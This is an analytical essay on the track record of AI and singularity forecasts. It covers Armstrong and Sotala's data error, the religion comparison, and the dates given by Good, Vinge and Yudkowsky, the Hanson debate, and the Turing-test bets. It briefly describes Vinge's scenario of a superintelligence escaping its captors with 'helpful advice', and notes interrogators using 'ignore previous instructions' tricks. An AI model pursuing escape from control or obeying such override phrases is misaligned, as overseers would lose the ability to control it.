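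If everyone predicted AI for the year of their own eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would say 50 years, a 70-year-old would say 10, and the correlation between age and predicted years until AI would be −1. If forecasters aged 30 to 70 instead each picked a date at random from the years they had left before 80, the correlation would still be about −0.53. Chance could easily move a correlation by 0.1 or 0.2 in a sample of 65, but it is very unlikely to produce −0.017 if the true correlation is −0.53.

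The law could still hold in the cases Maes had in mind. AI Impacts points out that uploading or a singularity might save someone from death, while human-level AI wouldn't do so directly. Most of the dataset concerns human-level AI, and nobody has compiled a comparable one for uploading. AI Impacts also proposes testing for wishful thinking more generally by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Some people who expect superhuman AI soon think it will probably kill everyone, so a wish to live forever can't explain their forecasts.

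### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years, and 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread, which made the newer ones look no better informed.

They mention a possible motive for predicting a date twenty years away. The forecaster gets credit for working on something important, but will probably have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. Maes suspected people of choosing dates they would live to see, whereas this motive would lead them to choose dates after their careers end.

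An honest forecaster could also keep predicting AI in twenty years, because a constant 3.4% chance of arrival each year always puts the median date twenty years away. But at that rate, AI would have had an 87.5% chance of arriving between 1950 and 2010, so its absence was a good reason to lower the yearly estimate.

The sample may explain part of the pattern. In the early decades of computing, many sceptics said AI was impossible and gave no date, so they don't appear among the 95. People who make public predictions also tend to have something exciting to say. When AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar people, the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later.

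Large surveys of AI researchers don't show forecasts staying a fixed number of years ahead. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences gave a combined 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports 2060 from a late 2019 survey that used a slightly different definition. By 2023 the median was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

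The predicted date for AI moved 14 years earlier, and its distance from the time of the forecast fell from 45 years to 24. If researchers always placed AI the same distance away, the date would have moved one year later every year. The 2023 answer does fall in the range that Armstrong and Sotala considered suspicious, but researchers gave it after a period of rapid progress in language models, which is a better explanation than a habit of saying "twenty years".

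### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper's most damaging finding was that experts' predicted dates for AI looked just like non-experts', because it implied that knowing about AI didn't help anyone predict it. In May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that the paper hadn't compared experts with non-experts.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but had one for how each forecaster arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala's paper reported. The label seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date was therefore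 counted as a non-expert.

Kurzweil, Brooks, I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each had at least one prediction in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a "non-expert" and the journalist Brad Darrach as an "expert".

When AI Impacts grouped the forecasters by the work they did, clear differences appeared. The median dates below come from the cleaned dataset, and Armstrong contributed the percentages to Grace's post:

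| Forecasters | Median date, predictions since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. The differences also don't show that experts know more, because two groups of experts have medians 18 years apart. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so a survey of AGI researchers will find many optimists even if none of them is engaging in wishful thinking. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection makes experts' dates too early by decades. If so, selection biases forecasts much more than the wish to live forever does, since that wish shows almost no effect in the same data.

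Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) wrote that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed, but proud that they had published the spreadsheet, which allowed someone to catch the error.

Sotala withdrew the comparison but still concluded that experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive. His three remaining reasons didn't depend on the mislabelled column: experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that people rarely become good at this kind of task, partly because AI forecasters almost never learn whether they were right. This was a full revision, because Sotala said publicly what was wrong and which of his arguments survived. The false finding stood for four years even though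 anyone could have downloaded the data, which shows that people who assess forecasts need checking as much as forecasters do.

### "Rapture of the nerds"

The comparison to religion is about what people hope for as well as when they expect it. Its best-known version is a joke that calls the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the end of the world. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel.

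In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel trapped in a bad world and a failing body, and who expect a perfect world and a new body. He also argued that such promises bring AI researchers prestige and funding.

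Geraci described these beliefs but did not test their dates, and their resemblance to religion is very weak evidence about whether the dates are right. A correct forecast of a technology that would end death would sound as much like a promise of heaven as a mistaken one. The resemblance is a better reason to give little weight to how many people believe the forecast, since promises of eternal life have often attracted believers without much evidence.

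A reader of Armstrong's 2012 post tried to use the comparison as a forecasting method by looking for other predictions that had stayed less than fifty years away for decades. The only obvious examples he found were the flying car and religious prophecies such as the Second Coming. Another reader called this "reference class tennis", meaning that people choose whatever comparison gives the answer they already expected. The first reader replied that he had considered space travel, but that its predicted dates had converged as engineers developed rockets in the 1940s and 1950s. That distinction was reasonable at the time, but researchers have since begun to change their dates for AI in response to engineering too. Their dates barely changed between the first two big surveys, but by 2023 they had moved 13 years earlier.

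Two essays in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which also contains Modis's chapter, treat belief in the singularity as a kind of faith. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot wrote about the hope that people will live on as software. This hope depends on the idea that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could run in place of a brain. But a computer could also run the pattern twice, and two people living separate lives can't both be the original. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to survive by uploading, but it doesn't affect the forecast that machines will become more intelligent than people.

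Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello asked what support people have for believing in momentous, unseen events far off in time, such as the miracles of Christianity. They found that the case for the singularity failed both as a rational proof and as an argument from evidence, and concluded that its believers are "fideists", people who believe on faith. Their argument didn't rely on anyone's hopes or fears, and they said explicitly that it didn't mean the singularity won't happen.

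Their form of the charge is the strongest, because a proponent can answer it only with better arguments. It applies best to people who consider the singularity inevitable, and less well to someone who gives a 30% chance of a defined milestone by a certain year and says what would change that estimate. The accusation of faith also fits some critics, such as those who were sure that machines would never perform certain tasks that machines later performed.

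### Replies to the comparison

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil responded to the writer George Gilder, who had described Kurzweil's views as a substitute for the traditional faith that some people had lost. Kurzweil granted that there were similarities to religion, but said he had come to his views by trying to time his inventions, not by looking for a replacement for it.

That may well be how Kurzweil started, but he has a large personal stake in the result. In 2004 he co-wrote a health book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and he has said he hopes AI will one day let him recreate his father, who died in 1970. His stake matters most where he asks readers to trust his judgement. If he would have predicted a singularity in 2045 whatever the evidence showed, his prediction is not evidence for it. But he published his data and his formula, so Modis could check them for mistakes without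 considering his motives.

Yudkowsky replied more generally in his 2007 essay "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence" that any idea, however good, will attract some foolish supporters. Pointing at them therefore proves nothing, and critics must answer the best arguments of the strongest advocates. This is correct, but it is a demanding rule for critics, who may reasonably want to know why so many people accept the weaker arguments.

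Eden objects to the label for a different reason. He complains that words such as "cultish" suggest there is nothing to discuss, so people dismiss warnings about dangerous AI without reading them. This is a fair complaint about the jokes, but not about the essays by Proudfoot and Bringsjord's group, which he helped to publish. He also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that change is accelerating and that superhuman intelligence may come, but sees no reason to think this step will matter more than earlier ones in the history of the universe. Chaisson's view includes no apocalypse, so people can evidently accept much of the technical case without the part that resembles religion.

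### When a date passes

If belief in the singularity works like a religion, research on failed prophecies might predict how believers will react when a forecast fails. The most famous study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants joined a small group near Chicago led by Dorothy Martin, who said that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954. Members expected a flying saucer to rescue them. When neither arrived, the psychologists reported, the most committed members began looking for publicity and converts. Festinger explained that giving up the belief would have been too painful, and that each new convert made it easier to keep.

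Later researchers have doubted that this is typical. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied members of a church who had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. The members kept their faith but didn't try to convert anyone. The scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that groups usually decide that the prophecy came true in a way outsiders can't see. For example, some followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and later decided that the date marked an event in heaven.

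In a 2025 article that used Festinger's archived papers, Thomas Kelly also questioned the original case. He argued that Martin's group had looked for converts before the date, that most members soon abandoned the belief, and that the researchers had influenced the group. If Kelly is right, Festinger's best-known example doesn't support his theory.

No study seems to have followed believers in the singularity through a failed date in the same way. Some of them meet several of Festinger's conditions. They hold the belief deeply, have friends who share it, and have made commitments that are hard to undo, such as choosing a career or paying a company to freeze their bodies after death. But Festinger also required a prediction so specific that believers couldn't deny its failure. Kurzweil's date for the singularity is still nineteen years away. His failed predictions for 2009 were about things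 like roads and dictation software, and nobody's hope of eternal life depended on them.

Kurzweil conceded a few of those failures, said that others were only a few years late, and defended some forecasts with very loose readings. This doesn't look much like the response Festinger described, but the loose readings do resemble the reinterpretations that Melton found in religious groups. Tetlock collected similar excuses from political experts, whose forecasts, on subjects such as the future of the Soviet Union, didn't promise them an escape from death. Reinterpreting a failed forecast is therefore poor evidence that someone's belief is religious. A proper study could begin before the end of 2029, Kurzweil's deadline for a machine that passes the Turing test, by asking people who accept his forecasts what they would count as a failure.

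## Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky: dates given and withdrawn

Unlike Kurzweil's date for the singularity, I. J. Good's has already passed. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge gave a range of years ending in 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky once hoped to bring about the singularity himself by 2005. All three relied more on the idea of an intelligence explosion than on Kurzweil's curves. But that idea only describes what happens after machines become better than people at designing machines, so each needed another reason to pick a date.

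### Good's last invention

Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
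4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth requires the extra assumption that the improvements don't shrink so fast that the chain reaction stops.

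None of the steps includes a date. Good thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories and meanings. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM had asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network. Good came to think that neural networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Although he calculated that computers might send pulses a million times faster than the brain, he concluded that the machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel", doing a huge number of operations at once. Today's large neural networks run on chips that work this way, so Good was right about an important ingredient, but his date was decades too early.

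In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, apparently in about 1993 or 1994, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. The machine didn't arrive, but in 1965 he had called it only "more probable than not", which allowed that it might come later or never.

His view of what the machine would do changed much more. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good had in mind problems such as the nuclear arms race, which he thought people weren't clever enough to solve. In a 1998 autobiographical fragment, written in the third person and quoted by the New Statesman (2023), he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition meant nobody could stop the machines from taking over, and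 that "we are lemmings". His long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton also told Barrat that Good had changed his mind.

Good openly revised his judgment of the machine's value and gave a reason, but he kept the mechanism. He wrote the note two years before his deadline, with no ultraintelligent machine in sight, yet in the quoted lines he doesn't mention that the machine was late. He treats its arrival as something people can't prevent.

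### Vinge's window

Vinge admired Good's argument but complained in 1993 that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He thought nobody could keep such a machine under control. If you were locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set you free. He also argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Good would later give the same reason for pessimism.

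Vinge's essay gives two deadlines for superhuman intelligence. The first was thirty years, which ran out in 2023 without one. He added the second because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

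Vinge based his date on computer hardware. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where experts disagreed about how much hardware was needed. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. The majority expected to match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, close to Vinge's window. Another minority thought single neurons did so much computing that the computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

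If computing power doubled every eighteen months, even a ten-billion-fold increase would take only about fifty years. But Vinge thought progress might stop before then. In that case, he wrote, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Good had not offered a test like this. The result mostly favoured Vinge. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, mainly because the chips got too hot, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

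Vinge took seriously the possibility that his forecast would fail. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to computer engineers, Vinge (2005) presented the singularity as one scenario among several. In another, hardware and software stop improving, and programmers can only dig through old code or reinvent it. In 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

By 2010, friends were asking Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) answered that he still considered it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" and kept the same range of dates. The word "non-catastrophic" meant that a nuclear war that stopped technology would no longer count against his forecast. He also changed his favourite comparison for the singularity from the rise of humans among the animals to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex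 life appeared about half a billion years ago.

It was reasonable for Vinge to keep the window in 2010. Suppose that in 2005 he had spread a 90% probability evenly over the next twenty-five years and left 10% for later or never. After five years without a singularity, the 10% would have risen only to about 12%. By 2026 it would have reached 41%, leaving aside anything people had learned about AI since 2005. Vinge died in March 2024 and seems never to have withdrawn the window.

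His guess about the route to superhuman intelligence has proved less accurate than his guess about hardware. In 1993 he thought enhancing human intelligence would very likely be "a much easier road" than pure AI, and that the internet might get there first. AI has since advanced much faster than brain implants. But he expected the breakthrough to surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters", which is a fair description of how developers improve a neural network.

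Vinge's core claim doesn't depend on the dates he gave. In a 1995 *Wired* article, quoted by Elon University, he said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it's "only a small leap" to machines that are smarter. If 2030 passes without a singularity, that will show his date was wrong but won't refute this claim.

### Yudkowsky's target dates

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" on a mailing list. In the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay described AIs that design faster computers and then run on them, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. This hyperbolic growth gives a finite date, but only relative to the day machines match people.

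Over the next few years he gave several dates:

| Written | Date for the singularity |
|---|---|
| September 1999 | 2020 if others do the work, but he would like 2005 |
| January 2000 | target of 2010, preferably 2005 |
| January 2001 | about 2008, with a range up to 2020 |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 |

Some of these dates were goals. Yudkowsky explained in 1999 that AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box" without him in charge. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that would redesign itself until it was more intelligent, and thought about $100,000 would be enough to get started. He aimed for 2010 because he feared that someone would develop nanotechnology and wipe out humanity in a war fought with it, and he thought a superhuman AI could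 prevent that. He said 2010 was not the most likely date.

He later used this distinction to defend himself, writing that he had a "target date" and did not "project" one. That defence fits the *Plan*, but not all his statements. When someone on the mailing list asked about his prediction, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, gave a range and a more likely range inside it, both now past, and didn't call either a target.

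His reasons for moving the date are more revealing. In January 2001 a reader recalled that Yudkowsky had first said 2035, then 2025 and now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date, and gave four reasons:

- He had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand.
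- Nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, AI and cognitive science had moved faster than he expected.
- He had started asking when he needed to do things if he wanted to do them before the singularity.

The first reason was wrong, and the last is about planning and gives no evidence that the event will come sooner. The second could explain the whole change. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, needing a thousandth as much brings the date forward by fifteen years, and needing a ten-thousandth as much brings it forward by twenty. Yudkowsky moved his date forward by seventeen years, from 2025 to 2008. So although his mechanism was self-improvement, his date may have depended largely on an estimate of the brain's computing power, as Kurzweil's did.

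### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for speed depended on his belief that a superintelligence would be good. He reasoned that if there is a right thing to do, a mind much smarter than ours will discover it and do it. Yudkowsky (2004) was already calling his belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake, and in the autumn of 2008 he described his change of mind in a series of blog posts. In one of them, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he recounts realising that he could have destroyed the world by succeeding, and that nothing in nature would have stopped him. He had come to think that a mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so building one quickly, before anyone knows how to choose its goals, is about the most dangerous thing a person could do.

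Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is one of the most complete public reversals by any singularity proponent. He named the error, explained how he had made it and redirected his career. He did so before his predicted dates had passed, so he wasn't excusing a missed deadline. Like Good, he went from thinking superintelligent machines would save humanity to thinking they would probably destroy it, but he still expected an intelligence explosion.

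Yudkowsky gave up dates more gradually. In a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't tell that it's near. Wilbur Wright, for example, told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

Yudkowsky made a more technical argument in 2021, in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He was replying to a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky said the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He argued that forecasters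 can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph but know very little about the other two. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 correctly predicted how powerful computers would be in 2010 but wrongly expected them to bring human-level AI.

This argument counts just as much against Yudkowsky's own 2001 forecast. In 2001 he wrote that the brain needs so many parallel parts only because each is so slow, and that a spreadsheet would need them too if it ran on a processor that slow. That claim helped to bring his date forward. Oddly, his essay twenty years later repeats it, with the same spreadsheet, as evidence that a machine could match the brain with less computing power, though he no longer uses it to calculate a year.

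Yudkowsky has said a little about dates since then. In the 2021 essay he called naming particular years harmful, then admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though Astral Codex Ten notes that he wasn't completely serious. A reader later pointed out on a forum that Yudkowsky had repeatedly called people foolish for expecting AI around 2050, which would be unfair if it arrived after 2037. The reader concluded that he must be confident it would come earlier, which seems right. "Well before 2050" is a vague forecast, but it could still turn out to be wrong.

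In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still treat the outcome as much easier to predict than the date. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. Rapid self-redesign is still part of their argument, but the argument depends on it less than Yudkowsky's early essays did, since they think an AI could become dangerous without it.

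### The debate with Hanson

Economist Robin Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the mechanism, and in late 2008 they debated it in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book. According to the book's foreword, they disagreed about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one AI project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

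Hanson did expect explosive growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. The two transitions sped up growth by factors of roughly 280 and 60. Another of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. But no single tribe or factory took over the world in the earlier transitions, because innovations spread. Hanson thought intelligence consists of many useful tools and pieces of knowledge, and that any one project must get most of them from others.

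A project that does 1% of the world's AI research would have to become 99 times as productive just to match everyone else combined, even if no one else improved. Doubling its productivity would raise the world's total by only 1%. To take over, it would have to find a long series of large improvements by itself and keep them secret.

Yudkowsky's best answer was that self-improvement could produce such a series. Human researchers can't redesign their own brains, while an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the research. He argued that the process would probably either fizzle out or go extremely fast, because only a narrow range of conditions would keep it at a pace people could follow. His main evidence was human evolution, in which a few changes to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the moon. Hanson could reply that people got to the moon by sharing what they learned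 over thousands of years, which is how he expected AI to develop too.

Neither persuaded the other, but both made concessions. Hanson accepted that a local takeoff was possible and worth some people's time to study, although he thought it very unlikely. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no measurements of how much a given increase in intelligence would speed up the next one. In a 2013 technical report, which the book includes, he called this the central open question and asked researchers to study it.

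### How they read large models

The success of large neural networks doesn't fit either position well. One general method, trained on a great deal of text, can now do work that once required many separate programs, which counts against Hanson. He had also asked AI experts how far their fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability, so he calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries. That now looks far too slow. But large models learn from knowledge that millions of people accumulated, and several companies have built models of similar ability, which is consistent with Hanson's position.

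Yudkowsky's early picture of how to build an AI has held up badly. In the *Plan*, he denied that a few simple principles would be enough, even with a great deal of added hardware or knowledge. Developers of large models have got a long way with roughly that combination. His $100,000 start-up budget would be a very small fraction of the cost of training a large model.

He has acknowledged part of this, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected the technology to get. But he also thinks the evidence favours his side of the debate. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and passed the best human players within days, showed how quickly a simple design could surpass people. Hanson replied that success at a board game was little evidence about the complexity of general intelligence. In March 2023,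 with language models in the news, Hanson still thought that a local takeoff required a string of unlikely assumptions, including that the owners wouldn't notice what their AI was doing.

Yudkowsky has a point about speed, but AlphaGo Zero didn't redesign itself, and engineers rather than models produced most of the progress in language models up to 2023. Fast progress without self-improvement makes an early date for AI more plausible, but it doesn't show that self-improvement leads to an explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Tom Davidson added self-improvement to Cotra's model in 2023, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. It says that even 2043 now feels late, although self-improvement had "barely begun to have effects" at the time of writing. On that account, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but self-improvement, the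 mechanism he had defended against Hanson, was not yet the reason.

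## Bets between proponents and critics

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero showed, partly because they had never agreed on a result that would settle their debate. People who bet have to agree in advance on the wording of the prediction, a deadline and a judge, and whoever is wrong loses money, reputation or both. That leaves much less room to reinterpret the prediction later.

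Outsiders learn less about what each person believes. If someone stakes *a* to win *b*, the bet is worth taking when the chance of winning is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Accepting a bet with equal stakes implies only that a person thinks they have at least a 50% chance of winning, so they might be 55% sure or 99% sure. A bet on a single deadline also doesn't show how likely someone thinks the event is by other dates. A critic who bets against an event happening by 2029 may expect it in 2031 or never.

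### Kapor against Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that "By 2029 no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test." It was the first bet on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

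Each wrote an essay explaining why he expected to win. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) pointed out that a judge can ask about anything in human life. People know what things feel and smell like because they have bodies, and emotions shape what they think. Kapor argued that most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody writes it down, so a computer can't get it from books. A smart judge who asked about such experiences would therefore expose the machine. He granted that a computer might get a perfect SAT score or win the quiz show *Jeopardy*, because he thought those depended on recalling facts.

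*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) says Kurzweil based his case on his usual plan to reverse-engineer the brain. He also expected the machine to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that Kurzweil was only assuming that the brain's information processing would be enough, when hormones and emotions also affect how people think. He added that AI enthusiasts had long been over-optimistic, as in the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that were supposed to match human specialists but could handle only narrow subjects.

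Large language models, which developers built without reverse-engineering the brain, have weakened the arguments in both essays. Kapor seems to have underestimated how much a machine can infer about unspoken experience from the way people write about other subjects.

### The rules of the bet

Alan Turing left most details of his test open, so Kapor and Kurzweil specified many of them. Their rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), set the deadline at the end of 2029. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and together they choose a third member with a middle position.

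The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, or 24 hours in all. All four candidates may invent a life story. No judge or foil may have intelligence enhanced by a machine, even an external computer. Read strictly, this rule could exclude a judge who relies on an AI assistant at work.

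To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

This is a demanding standard even for a perfect imitation. Suppose the judges can only guess, and each of them calls the candidate ranked lowest the machine. Each judge then has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the computer, so the chance that it fools at least two of them is

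3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ ≈ 84%

The ranking requirement is harder to pass. Across all the ways that three judges could rank four candidates, a perfect imitation would pass in 9 cases out of 16, or about 56%. A computer that passes the ranking also passes the first requirement. Kapor and Kurzweil required at least three such trials in a session but didn't specify how many the computer has to pass. A perfect imitation would have a 92% chance of passing at least one trial out of three, but only an 18% chance of passing all three, so the committee could decide the bet by choosing how many passes to require.

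The Long Now Foundation is due to hold a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil or a committee member can call an earlier one by raising the money for it. Kurzweil could have tried to claim an early win in 2014, when contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Instead, he posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, found the chatbot lacking, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He was much stricter here than when he graded his own predictions for 2009, for which he had no agreed rules to apply.

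### The 2025 Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, made a stronger claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, and then had to pick the person.

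Some of the AI systems were told to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators mistook each system for the person. At 50%, they can't tell the system from the person.

| System | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
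| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't just guessing. With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen concluded that it had passed the standard version of the test. Their conclusion seems right for short conversations with untrained judges.

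The result doesn't meet the terms of the bet. The committee didn't organise the test, and interrogators split five minutes between two conversations, whereas the bet allows two hours for each. Half of the games had eight messages or fewer. Posing as a teenager who gives short answers and doesn't claim to know much works well for five minutes, but it would be difficult to keep up for two hours with a judge determined to expose it. Jones and Bergen mention the Kurzweil–Kapor rules as one of many possible variations, and suggest that researchers next try longer tests, expert judges and rewards for getting the answer right.

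Some of their data count against Kapor's expectation that asking about human experiences would expose a machine. Such questions were among the least effective strategies. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or used tricks such as telling the AI to ignore its previous instructions. People who knew more about language models weren't consistently better at spotting one. But a short chat can't show whether detailed questions about bodies and feelings would eventually work.

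In September 2025, six months after the paper, forecasters still treated the bet as open but expected Kurzweil to win. The 524 people who had answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85%. On a related question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, 174 forecasters had a median date of April 2029, which implies slightly better than even odds by the end of that year. Either the two groups disagreed, or forecasters thought the bet's rules were easier to meet than the adversarial test's.

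### Marcus against Brundage

The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person, and a machine might do that without being able to do much useful work. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, chose a list of tasks instead. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten by the end of 2027:

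- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film well enough to explain the plot and know when to laugh; do much the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
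- **The most capable people:** write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots.

If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On money alone, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needed only a 9% chance. Marcus may have been much more confident than that, and both men warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes and the loser mainly suffers damage to his reputation.

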